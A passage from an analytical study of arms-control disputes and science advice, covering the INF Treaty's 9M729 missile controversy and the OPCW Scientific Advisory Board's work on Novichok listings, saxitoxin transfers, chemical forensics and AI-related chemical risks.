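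Washington was cautious about sharing evidence because, according to Coats, Russia kept asking for more information in order to find out how the United States had detected the violation. American officials had worried about revealing their detection methods since the SCC began work. They still raised the question in 2013, but gave the Russians less evidence to respond to.

Christopher Ford of the National Security Council named the 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Until then, Coats said, Russia had not acknowledged that the missile existed. Afterwards it admitted having the missile but said its range was legal. It had taken four and a half years from the first complaint for the two governments to start arguing about a particular missile's range.

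Coats's account of the tests also drew a response within two months, when a Russian general made specific claims about launches from the test site. These exchanges suggest that earlier disclosure would have made the argument more precise, though it might not have led to an agreement. By the time Coats spoke, Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty.

The United States never gave Russia or the public its evidence that the missile fired from the mobile launcher was the same as the one fired from the fixed launcher. Podvig and Woolf believe that this evidence was convincing. The United States shared it with some NATO allies, who accepted the conclusion, and VOA reported that the Dutch government said it had verified the violation from its own intelligence. The Dutch finding is probably the best public support for the charge, but it could not replace evidence that Russia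 had to answer.

### The missile in its canister

Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, gave Russia's first detailed defence in November 2018. He described the 9M729 as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a mobile launcher system. He said Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 kilometres. The test was weak evidence because Russia had chosen the fuel load and had known about the American accusation for four years.

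On 23 January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers and journalists the missile's canister and launcher, but not the missile. TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers* reported that American officials stayed away. General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, said the 9M729 was a modernised 9M728, an older Iskander missile. He said it had a more powerful warhead and better guidance, and that the extra weight had cut its range from 490 kilometres to 480. In TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, he also said that the factory loaded the fuel and that troops could not add more.

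His argument about fuel works only if a missile's "standard design mode" means the fuel that the factory supplies. If it means a full tank, the important figure is the tank's capacity. In a blog post that day, *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, Podvig (2019) noted that the Russian cutaway drawing showed the two missiles with virtually identical tanks and engines. This similarity offers limited reassurance about the 9M729's range because, according to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts thought that the older missile, also known as the R-500, could itself fly several times further than the 360 kilometres to which Russia had tested it.

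Matveyevsky also said that Russia had launched about 100 missiles from the Kapustin Yar site between 2008 and 2014, and that all the surface-to-surface missiles among them, apart from strategic ones, had stayed within the INF limits. The Americans could check this claim. Coats had said that Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well beyond 500 kilometres, and Podvig inferred that Coats meant Kapustin Yar.

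Both men could be right only if Matveyevsky had left naval missiles out of his count. The table he showed listed none, although Russia must have tested its long-range naval missile, the Kalibr, somewhere. In 2014 a source in the Russian defence ministry told the press about a 2,600-kilometre test of a naval missile from a platform on land. If Russia had such tests in mind, it could argue that the missile fired over a long distance was not the 9M729. Podvig and Woolf report that this was apparently Russia's position.

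Podvig urged the United States to say publicly which part of Matveyevsky's statement was false, though he did not expect it to. A technical commission could have compared each side's list of launches and tried to determine which missile had made each long flight. But only ten days remained before the American deadline, and no session was planned.

### Targets, drones and launch tubes

Russia made its counter-claims partly to answer one accusation with another, but two of them predated the American charge by more than a decade. Some were much stronger than others.

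One of the oldest complaints was about the rockets that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests, which resembled intermediate-range missiles. Article VII permitted such research rockets if they used no stages from the missiles that the treaty had eliminated and served only to test something other than themselves. Each side could have up to 35 launchers for them, all fixed, above ground and at declared sites. The United States said that its targets qualified, as Sputnik (2019) reported. That is a good answer, because engineers use target rockets to test interceptors, and the article did not forbid a resemblance to banned missiles.

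Russia had a better textual argument about armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched ones that delivered weapons over the forbidden distances. An armed drone that takes off from a runway fits that description. The United States replied that a drone is not a "missile". Most people would agree because a drone normally returns and lands, but the treaty's definition did not depend on whether the vehicle returned.

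The existing definition no longer fit new technology, and the SVC could have dealt with this through a one-sentence agreed statement, for example one excluding aircraft designed to return and land. The parties never adopted one, although Russia raised the subject while the commission was still meeting.

The third complaint concerned the Mk-41, a set of vertical launch tubes that the US Navy uses for several kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk cruise missile. In May 2016 the United States activated a land-based missile defence site with similar tubes in Romania, and it was building another in Poland. Russia said the tubes could launch Tomahawks at its territory. The sites' interceptor missiles were legal because the treaty exempted missiles designed only to hit objects in the air or in space.

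The treaty classified a launcher by what it had held or fired. Arms Control Today pointed out that the Mk-41 launcher had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile, and that the Tomahawks on ships were legal sea-launched weapons. The Americans therefore had the stronger case under the treaty's wording. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*, said the land version also lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a Tomahawk.

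Satellites cannot detect software, and a country can install it later, so Russia had to rely on the American government's assurances about what American launchers could do. The United States did not accept Russia's stated range for the 9M729.

### Exhibitions that never happened

In *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (The Moscow Times), Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, proposed that each side show the other its equipment. The SVC would work out how Russia could exhibit a 9M729 to American experts, who would look at features that affect range, such as the size of the fuel tank, while the Russians covered up the rest. In return, Russian experts could visit the sites in Romania and Poland and have some of the tubes opened to confirm that they held interceptors.

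Pifer's precedent was a dispute about underground nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited them to 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately and in 1984 accused Moscow of a "likely" violation. In 1987 each government agreed to let the other's experts measure a test at its site. The Americans buried a cable near the Soviet device and recorded how fast the explosion crushed the cable. The measurements succeeded, the two sides agreed on further checks, and the United States ratified the treaty in 1990.

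The comparison is useful but imperfect, because those experts measured the quantity in dispute, whereas nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made this objection in January 2019. It was a good reason to dismiss a display of a closed canister but a weaker reason to reject Pifer's idea, because the size of the tank would have set an upper limit on the fuel. The Americans could also have asked to watch a fully fuelled missile fly until its fuel ran out.

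A harder problem was that Russia would choose which missile to exhibit. To confirm that it matched the one in the earlier long-range tests, American experts would have had to compare it with US intelligence on those tests. Their questions might have revealed the sources that Washington was protecting.

In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia proposed an exchange much like Pifer's. Russia would display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range if the United States demonstrated that its launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused, saying that Russia had to verifiably destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure.

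If the American evidence was right, this demand followed from the treaty, which banned every missile of a type if any missile of that type had a forbidden range. Agreeing to an exhibition would have reopened a settled question when Russia had already deployed several battalions of the missile. But because the United States refused, nobody found out how much Russia was willing to show. Russia made the offer 18 days before the United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal, which Trump had announced three months earlier.

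Under Obama, the obstacle had been different. Podvig and Woolf write that his administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation, even as an inadvertent one, and promise to correct it before the two sides discussed details. Russia could have held an exhibition without admitting a violation, because it could have presented the display as proof of its innocence.

### Was it a lack of political will?

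Podvig and Woolf compare the 9M729 dispute with two that the governments settled, one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Gorbachev agreed to dismantle, and one over the RS-24 missile, which the JCIC fitted into START. They conclude that the parties' commitment to arms control mattered most, and that good procedures and clear rules can give leaders more options.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | RS-24 | 9M729 |
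|---|---|---|---|
| Where the governments took it first | SCC | JCIC | High-level talks |
| Facts that both sides accepted | The radar's position and direction | Shared data on the missile and its launcher | Almost none about the disputed tests |
| The rule | Clear on where early-warning radars could stand | Detailed, with some room for interpretation | Vague on cruise missiles' range |
| Access on the ground | One guided visit | Regular inspections | None after 2001 |
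| Political interest in a settlement | Gorbachev wanted START | Neither side wanted a dispute | Weak on both sides by 2018 |

The INF Treaty is the only failure among the three cases, and almost every condition was unfavourable at once, so the comparison cannot show which cause mattered most. Explaining the failure by a lack of political will requires evidence from before the treaty collapsed. Inferring political will from the outcome is circular, because any settlement would then count as proof that leaders wanted one.

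NTI's *US-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019) says that Russia had threatened to leave the treaty in 2007. In October 2016 Putin complained that almost all of Russia's neighbours had missiles that it could not have, though he said it would keep to the treaty. Russia then deployed the 9M729 within weeks of the Special Verification Commission's first session in 13 years. The US Congress told the Pentagon in late 2017 to start a programme for a road-mobile missile with a banned range, and when Trump announced the withdrawal he cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. But an urgent military danger did not force the United States to leave, since James Mattis, Trump's defence secretary, had told the Senate in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

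Political will therefore explains the last two years well. It explains 2013 to 2016 less well, because the Obama administration wanted to save the treaty but withheld the missile's name and avoided the commission. Political will could account for those choices only if the term covered every decision a government makes. Secrecy explains them more specifically, and Russia's change of position after November 2017 supports that explanation.

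Another explanation, the lapse of inspections in 2001, is weaker than it looks, because inspectors working under the old rules would probably have missed the 9M729. They could visit only places listed in the treaty, where they mostly counted missiles and launchers. They watched the gate at Votkinsk, which made ballistic missiles, but had no right to inspect other missile factories. The treaty also exempted research launch sites from inspection, and by Podvig's account the site at Kapustin Yar was one of them. The parties would have needed new inspections designed for cruise missiles.

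Vague rules did more harm. Russia first complained about drones and targets when relations were better, inspections were still running or had only just ended, and the SVC was meeting, but the governments still didn't settle the complaints. The rule on test launchers was more dangerous, because it let a country collect long-range data on a missile without identifying it.

The commission could probably have narrowed that gap without an amendment by using its power to agree on measures to improve the treaty's effectiveness. The parties could have agreed to give ten days' notice of every long-range cruise missile test from land, name the missile type, and show how it differed from any they fired from trucks. Their navies might have objected, since the treaty did not otherwise affect naval missiles, and a country set on cheating could have sent false notices. But false notices would have given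 the Americans a specific statement to challenge when the tests reportedly began in 2008. By then the commission had not met for five years.

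## Scientific advice under the Chemical Weapons Convention

In the 9M729 dispute, every technical judgement came from a government with a stake in the answer. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have another source of advice, the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB). Its 25 experts report to the Director-General of the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention. They serve in a personal capacity, so they can give unwelcome advice without conceding anything on their countries' behalf. But the board cannot make decisions, whereas delegates to a commission such as the SCC could agree on rules because they represented the governments that had to keep them.

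The convention needs this advice for a narrower purpose than the missile treaties would have. It bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, listed or not, so the ban already covers newly invented ones. But the rules on declarations and inspections cover only some chemicals and factories, and inspectors can find only what their methods detect. These rules and methods can go out of date, and most of the board's advice is about them.

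### How the board works

Negotiators wrote the board into the convention, which they finished in 1992. Article VIII requires the Conference of all member states to direct the Director-General to set up the board, so that the Director-General can give governments specialised advice on science and technology. The article left the details to terms of reference, which the Conference adopted in December 1997, and the board first met the following year. Because the terms are a separate decision, the Conference can change them without amending the convention, as it did in 2004 to enlarge the board from 20 members to 25.

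The terms of reference of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board require it to assess and report on scientific and technical developments that matter to the convention. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General chooses among them. According to the OPCW information sheet *Science Advice, Science Diplomacy and Science Communication*, members can serve two consecutive three-year terms and elect a chair each year. The terms of reference also let the Director-General create a temporary working group on a single subject, which can include outside specialists.

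A member who serves in a personal capacity may still work for a government. Günter Povoden, who chaired the board in 2024, is a colonel at an Austrian armed forces centre for defence against chemical and other unconventional weapons. In May 2024 he told his colleagues that their advice was "objective, impartial, and free from political influence". The rules support this independence with fixed terms and a code of conduct, but they cannot guarantee it.

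### From a suggestion to a report

The board sometimes gives advice at the Director-General's request, as in July 2018, when it answered a question about new types of nerve agent. It also gives advice on its own initiative. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) records that in May 2024 the members recommended a temporary working group on AI. They wanted its terms of reference drafted carefully, ideally after a workshop, so that the group would answer specific questions. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, announced the group to the Executive Council in July.

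The group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 15 members from 14 countries, only three of whom were on the board at the time. The others came from universities, the Austrian armed forces and organisations such as Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical synthesis. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a board member who worked for the consultancy Accenture, chaired the group. It met in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, held regular online meetings in between, and heard 26 presentations.

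The group's terms of reference included questions about which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to use, what warning signs might reveal misuse, and whether existing AI safeguards could help protect the convention. The report came out in March 2026, 22 months after the board proposed the group.

A working group's findings go to the full board, which considers them and makes recommendations to the Director-General. The Director-General then sends the member states a written response to the board's work, and has considerable discretion over how strongly to support its advice. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), Director-General Arias agreed that the board should hold workshops before the next review conference and picked out three of its proposed topics as particularly useful. He asked for more work on pesticides, including the drones and sprayers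 that spread them, but merely noted some other research. A Director-General cannot hide unwelcome advice, however, because the states also receive the board's report.

The OPCW can scale back what the board recommends. In 2023 the board recommended a working group on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, a politically sensitive subject, and in 2024 it asked the OPCW to keep considering the idea. In June 2025 Arias supported the subject as a workshop topic. The choice of a workshop may have had more to do with capacity than politics, since the board already had two working groups running.

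### Chemicals made by living cells

One of the board's clearest recommendations concerned the phrase "produced by synthesis" in the rules on industry. A member state must declare a factory that produced more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals by synthesis in the previous year. The negotiators had conventional chemical plants in mind, but companies can also make organic chemicals with enzymes, yeast or bacteria. If one factory makes 250 tonnes of a substance in a chemical reactor and another makes the same amount of it in a fermenter, the state clearly has to declare the first but may doubt whether it has to declare the second.

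A temporary working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology took up such questions and reported in June 2014. The board thought that "produced by synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical, including biological ones. This makes scientific sense because the product is the same however a factory makes it, and the states had already accepted that biological production of a scheduled chemical counts as production.

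Governments also had to consider how many more factories they would have to declare and perhaps open to inspectors. Taken literally, the board's reading would cover plants that ferment sugar into fuel alcohol, which make far more than 200 tonnes a year and pose little risk. The board had answered the scientific question, but governments still had to decide whether broader coverage was worth the trouble, and perhaps which industries to exempt. They discussed the reading for years without adopting it.

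### Better inspections and chemical forensics

Advice about the OPCW's own methods has a better chance of being adopted, because its staff can often act on it without a new rule. In June 2015 another working group reported on verification and recommended a more analytical approach that used all available information the staff could verify. Some of this still needed the states' help. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board Documents*, an index of the board's papers, includes an October 2015 list of actions proposed for the states.

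Progress has been slow on at least the basic task of making declarations machine-readable. In 2026 the AI group recommended that the staff convert past and current declarations and store them in a searchable database. Analysts cannot easily look for inconsistencies across thousands of pages that a computer cannot read.

Chemical forensics means analysing a sample to learn more than which chemical it contains, such as where or how the chemical was made. This became more important in June 2018, when the Conference voted to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The board had held a workshop on the subject in Helsinki two years earlier. A working group on investigative science reported in December 2019, and in 2024 a new group began a two-year study to build on its findings and identify the remaining gaps. The new group's report, the OPCW's *Chemical Forensics*,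 appeared in April 2026.

A government accused of a chemical attack will challenge any weakness in the investigators' method, so even ten years spent establishing what a technique can do can be justified. Arias told the board in 2024 that investigators needed validated results. The OPCW was already investing in the subject before the final report, with a forensics project under way that year at its new laboratory and training centre.

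The OPCW now has a practical reason to read the board's advice on forensics, because its investigators identify who carried out chemical attacks. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government welcomed their latest finding, which attributed a 2016 attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zita to the Assad government. That finding is not evidence that the board's advice improved the investigation.

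### Sixteen recommendations on AI

The AI group found that software for planning chemical syntheses or predicting toxicity could help the OPCW anticipate threats that the Schedules do not cover, but could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design a harmful chemical. The group also worried about automated laboratories that take instructions remotely. If these mean that a weapons programme needs fewer skilled people on site, some of the traditional signs of a programme may disappear.

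The group made 16 recommendations, which fall into five areas.

| Area | Examples of what the group recommended |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Keep assessing AI after the group's mandate ends; follow automated laboratories closely |
| Outreach | Keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for chemical synthesis and warn them of the risks; draw up signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise |
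| Verification | Use AI, with human review, to process declarations; test AI models for detecting chemicals |
| Staff and training | Hire data scientists and software engineers; build a secure chatbot and realistic simulations for inspectors |
| Help for member states | Run courses; pair countries that are advanced in AI with others that are not |

Fifteen of the recommendations are addressed to the OPCW or its staff, and only the proposal to pair countries is also addressed to the member states. None includes a change to the convention or its annexes. This makes the advice easier to carry out, because a Director-General with enough funding could start on most of it without a vote.

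The group noticed that some synthesis software is available to the public with no check on who is using it. It recommended that the OPCW raise awareness among the companies involved and promote "active governance approaches", but did not propose that governments require such checks. One of the group's members worked for a company in this business, as disclosed in the report. Specialists often have such ties, and there is no sign that this one shaped the recommendation, but it would matter more if a group were advising on binding rules for an industry.

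In 2024 the board advised the OPCW to employ or borrow experts on AI, and two years later the working group was still asking for them. The group also warned that AI was changing too quickly for any single study with a time limit to be enough. It used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine contributions into draft text, which its members reviewed.

The Executive Council had emerging technologies on its agenda for March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In *Statement of the European Union*, Spyros Attas (2026) welcomed the board's work on AI, and the UK welcomed the board's recommendations on emerging technologies, but neither statement commits a government to fund anything.

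Arias, who commissioned the report, has since left office. Sabrina Dallafior was Director-General by November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Much of the follow-up therefore depends on her. Some training of the kind the group wanted is already taking place. In September 2026 Xinhua reported on a four-day course in Hangzhou on AI and chemical safety for nearly 50 people from 31 countries. This was the second such course, so the courses did not begin because of the report.

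### When a review conference fails

The board's largest task is a report on science and technology for the conference that reviews the convention every five years. For the 2018 conference, the board and its working groups held 27 meetings and workshops and produced 33 reports. By custom, the states adopt a final document by consensus, and this document can endorse the board's advice and instruct the OPCW to act on it. They agreed on one in 2003, 2008 and 2013 but failed to in 2018 and 2023, mainly because they disagreed about chemical attacks in Syria and who was responsible.

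The board's advice on AI can be followed through the last three conferences.

| Conference | What the board reported | Final document | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | More data and chemical databases were becoming available | Agreed | Progress report on science recommendations, 2014 |
| 2018 | The OPCW should keep assessing AI and related fields | None agreed | Workshop on AI in chemistry, 2022 |
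| 2023 | The OPCW should closely monitor AI's risks and opportunities | None agreed | Meeting of experts and international conference, 2024; working group, 2025 |

Work on AI sped up after 2023 even though the conference had failed to agree on a consensus document. Such a document might have given the work more money or a firmer mandate, but the board and Director-General Arias could organise workshops and studies on their own authority. Arias also reported to the Executive Council, which meets several times a year.

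Failure to agree on a final document does more harm to advice that requires the states to act. The states lose an occasion to settle a point such as the meaning of "produced by synthesis". They could still vote on it at an ordinary session of the Conference, so the deadlock does not excuse them entirely. The deadlock also makes the board's influence harder to trace. The OPCW's index includes a progress report on the science recommendations from the 2013 review but none for the two later reviews. This is only weak evidence of neglect, since the index also omits the board's own 2023 report.

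### A model for other treaties?

Sarah Clapham and Peter Hotchkiss of the OPCW's staff presented the board as a positive example in a 2024 article in *Nature Reviews Chemistry*, arguing in the title that strong scientific advisory bodies "future-proof disarmament treaties". They know the board well, although they were also praising their own organisation. The board has given the states independent assessments since 1998, including in years when the states agreed on little else. "Future-proof" is too strong, because only governments can replace a rule that scientists identify as out of date.

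The board's working groups depend partly on donations, which limits what it can study. The OPCW's index lists five appeals between 2015 and 2022 for member states to contribute. The European Union and the United States paid for the AI group's activities, and China hosted its Shanghai meeting. A related competition, funded by the European Union and the United Kingdom, offered up to €65,000 to each of four research teams. Even if donors don't influence a group's findings, they can help decide which subjects get a group, so a subject that worries only poorer states may have to wait.

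The board also writes more than most diplomats can read. Its report on AI alone is about 120 pages long, and delegates in The Hague need to know which recommendations require their governments to act. The OPCW has tried briefings, short summaries and a programme called Science for Diplomats. Delegates who understand the advice may still not follow it, and the board has had to repeat itself several times. For example, it asked in 2023 and again in 2024 for a workshop on the chemicals that states added to the Schedules in 2019.

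The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it is to add such a board later. The treaty has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectorate or standing scientific board. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it, with scientific developments among its seven topics, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Qualified scientists were available. In February 2024 the IAP, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste as a trial advisory body, and they produced a report on AI and biosecurity.

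The working group's draft provides for a large Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that delegates agreed in February that the committee should have up to 25 members, the same number as the SAB, but continued to argue about who would appoint them. They also disagreed about whether a government could replace its expert if that person stepped down. Many delegations objected that this would make the experts look like government representatives. One proposal would have had the new body's chair draw up the list of members before the conference that created the body, which would have required appointing the chair before the body existed.

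The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided much of this by leaving appointments to a Director-General. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent official, and its members work by consensus. They are negotiating the scientific body alongside a mechanism for international cooperation, so a dispute about one can hold up the other. By late August 2026 they had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The working group had one five-day session left, in December. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned that without agreement at that session "the whole process risks imploding".

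## Turning scientific advice into new chemical rules

In 1999, the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) gave the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention its first substantive advice, on the toxin ricin, the salts of listed chemicals and the phrase "produced by synthesis". Carpenter recounts in *The First Year of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* that the Director-General accepted the advice on ricin and salts and recommended that the Conference of all member states endorse it. The Conference instead decided to keep studying all three subjects until the following May.

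The delay over "produced by synthesis" was probably a mistake. In 1999 the board already held the view it repeated in 2014, that biological processes should count. It expected this reading to add almost no declarations, though it warned that the number might grow as industry made more chemicals biologically. If it was right, the states could have settled the principle then with little added burden.

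### A general ban and three lists

The convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack or law enforcement, and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Because the definition names no chemicals, it also covers those that aren't on the convention's lists. Chlorine is on none of them, but Chemistry World points out that using it as a weapon in Syria was still a breach.

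The Schedules determine which chemicals a state must declare and must let inspectors monitor. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. Under the treaty text published by FAS, a state can acquire a total of no more than one tonne of these chemicals a year. It can send them only to another member, which must not pass them on, and both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. According to OPCW guidance (2020), states must also declare certain new Schedule 1 facilities at least 180 days before work begins.

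Suppose that in 2017 a defence laboratory made a few grams of an unlisted nerve agent to test gas masks. This broke no rule, and the laboratory did not have to declare the agent under Schedule 1. Making the same amount to poison someone would have broken the general ban, but an accuser would have had to show what the agent was for. Once the agent is on Schedule 1, making it in an undeclared laboratory is a breach even if it is only for testing gas masks. Listing therefore makes it easier to prove that a hidden programme is a breach, though it cannot force anyone to declare one.

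### Novichoks: 26 years and then 20 months

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, disclosed it in the Russian press in September 1992, the month negotiators finished the convention. He published a more detailed book in 2008. In its report for the 2013 review conference, the SAB mentioned his account but said it had "insufficient information to comment" on whether the agents existed.

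By then the story had been public for more than 20 years. The board has no intelligence service, and governments that knew more kept quiet. In a leaked 2009 cable, the American government told its diplomats to discourage discussion of Mirzayanov's book. The board's statement was honest, but no procedure required anyone to supply the missing information.

On 4 March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain, in the English city of Salisbury. The general ban already covered the attack, but the agent was not listed in any Schedule. The table traces the proposal that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands then made.

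| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Salisbury attack | 4 March 2018 | – |
| SAB advises the Director-General on new types of nerve agent | July 2018 | 4 months |
| The three states propose adding two families of chemicals | 16 October 2018 | About 3 months |
| OPCW staff evaluate the proposal | 14 December 2018 | 59 days |
| Executive Council recommends adoption | 14 January 2019 | 31 days |
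| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 85 days |
| Conference adopts the change | 27 November 2019 | 232 days |
| Change enters into force | 7 June 2020 | 193 days |

The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the date of the proposal, and reports by CBW Events give the dates of the Council's decision and Russia's objection. The convention's deadlines worked well. The staff finished their evaluation a day early, and the Council acted on the last of its 90 days. Russia then objected five days before the deadline for objections, which sent the proposal to the Conference. Otherwise the change would have entered into force in about October 2019, so the objection delayed it by roughly eight months.

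Russia made its own proposal about six weeks after the joint one, listing five families of chemicals. Both proposals covered the agent used in Salisbury. Many delegations were content with four of Russia's families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. The Council voted on the Russian proposal on 25 February 2019 and did not adopt it. Burundi objected to that result on the same day Russia objected to the joint proposal, so the Conference had to deal with both.

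The OPCW's staff had also concluded that the fifth family did not meet the criteria. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019), a summary of an article co-written by Gregory Koblentz, urged Russia to withdraw that family and the states to accept whatever else they could agree on. They largely did so. Russia's final text left out the disputed family, and CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) describes the chair adopting both proposals together, to applause.

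The staff's evaluation probably shaped this result more than the board's advice did, because it gave delegations a technical reason to accept most of Russia's proposal and reject the rest. Members, not the board or the staff, started the process. Any of them could have proposed a listing after 1997, but none did until someone had used the agent in an English city.

The procedure was fairly quick once three governments had proposed the change. It took just under 20 months to become binding on all 193 members, none of which had to ratify it, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed. The ABM Treaty's 1974 Protocol, between only two governments, took nearly two years to enter into force, even counting only from signature.

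### A 30-day wait for shellfish laboratories

The states had used the same procedure once before, to loosen a rule. Saxitoxin is a Schedule 1 chemical that also occurs naturally in shellfish, and food laboratories need tiny samples of it to calibrate their safety tests. After the convention took effect, a laboratory that ordered a sample from abroad had to wait out the 30-day notice period. At a meeting in September 1998, recorded in the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), scientists reported that deliveries that used to take days could now take six to eight weeks. Contamination is unpredictable, so a laboratory might run out just when it needed to test. Thirteen of the scientists signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk.

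The Executive Council recommended a change to the rules on saxitoxin transfers in January 1999. According to the CBW Conventions Bulletin (1999), no state had objected by 15 April, and the Council extended an interim guideline on these transfers to 12 October, when the change was due to take effect. The change took effect on 31 October. Since then, states have been able to send up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes and notify the OPCW as late as the time of transfer.

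| | Saxitoxin | Novichoks (joint proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A notice period | The list of chemicals |
| Effect on states | Less paperwork | New duties to declare and admit inspectors |
| Objections | None | One, from Russia |
| From the Council's recommendation to entry into force | About 9½ months | Nearly 17 months |

Saxitoxin was an easy case. The scientists could describe a specific harm and remedy, and no government lost anything by agreeing. Even so, the states granted only part of the request. The scientists had also asked for quick transfers for urgent research, but the exception covers research only if it counts as medical or diagnostic.

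A change that needs no ratification can still require legislatures to amend national laws. The OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) reports that several states were doing this to allow the faster transfers. Finland, the first to notify the OPCW, timed its new law to take effect on the same day as the change.

### Single chemicals or families?

Some entries in the Schedules name one chemical, while others describe a family of related ones. A single name is easy to apply because a customs officer can look for it on a shipping document and a laboratory can tell at once whether it must make a declaration. But a weapons designer may be able to avoid the listing by using a slightly different chemical, and the states would then need another year or two to add that one. A family entry can cover variants that nobody has made yet.

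A poison can still fall outside a listed family of chemicals. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent. The OPCW reported that October that the poison resembled chemicals in the new entries but was not on the Schedules. The general ban covered it anyway, and Quinn's *OPCW* quotes a joint statement from the 2021 Conference that still called it a Novichok.

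Wider families of chemicals would leave fewer gaps, but they would also cover chemicals that have civilian uses or would make poor weapons. Companies and laboratories would have to declare these chemicals, and inspectors would spend time on them. This is why the criteria for Schedule 1 matter, and why the fifth Russian family was a problem even for states that wanted broad coverage.

Listing may also publicise dangerous chemicals. A would-be poisoner could infer from an entry for a single agent that experts take it seriously. Listing a family reveals less, because it does not indicate which members would make effective weapons. Little about Novichoks was still secret by 2018, since Mirzayanov's book had been on sale for a decade, and secrecy had kept the board from giving advice. Koblentz and his co-author counted publicity as a benefit, because the proposals clarified which of the two families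 Mirzayanov had described included the Salisbury agent.

Silence is easier to justify when only a few governments know about an agent. They can rely on the general ban and keep the agent off the Schedules, though it would then not be subject to routine declarations or inspections. They could also brief the board or the OPCW's staff in confidence, so that a proposal would be ready if the secret came out. Doing so before the Salisbury attack might have shortened the seven-month gap between the attack and the first proposal.

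### Sprays that act on the brain

The convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Riot control agents such as tear gas irritate the senses for a short time. Other chemicals act on the central nervous system and can make people lose consciousness. The convention does not specify whether police may spray these.

In October 2002 Russian special forces used such chemicals to end a siege at a Moscow theatre. They freed hostages, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The following April the board reported that scientists were unlikely to find a chemical of this kind that was safe enough. In 2008 it warned that drug research was turning up many more candidates.

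For years the states could not agree even on what to call these chemicals. Switzerland used "incapacitants" in 2008 and "incapacitating chemical agents" in 2013. Australia thought such wording was holding back the debate, and in 2014 it proposed "CNS-acting chemicals", which said that they act on the central nervous system without implying that they would merely incapacitate people.

In April 2018 the board reported that these chemicals did not meet the convention's definition of a riot control agent. It added that their safety margin as aerosols could be very low, partly because a spray spreads unevenly and people react to it differently. Australia, Switzerland and the United States drafted a decision, and the Executive Council recommended it in March 2021. The Conference adopted it on 1 December 2021, 19 years after the siege and three and a half years after the board's report.

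In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the Conference declared such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" without amending the convention or adding anything to the Schedules. The understanding covers a class of chemicals, one way of delivering them and one purpose, so states do not have to update a list when chemists find another member of the class. The Conference noted that its understanding rested on current knowledge and asked the board for an update at least before every review conference.

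### Did a vote rewrite the treaty?

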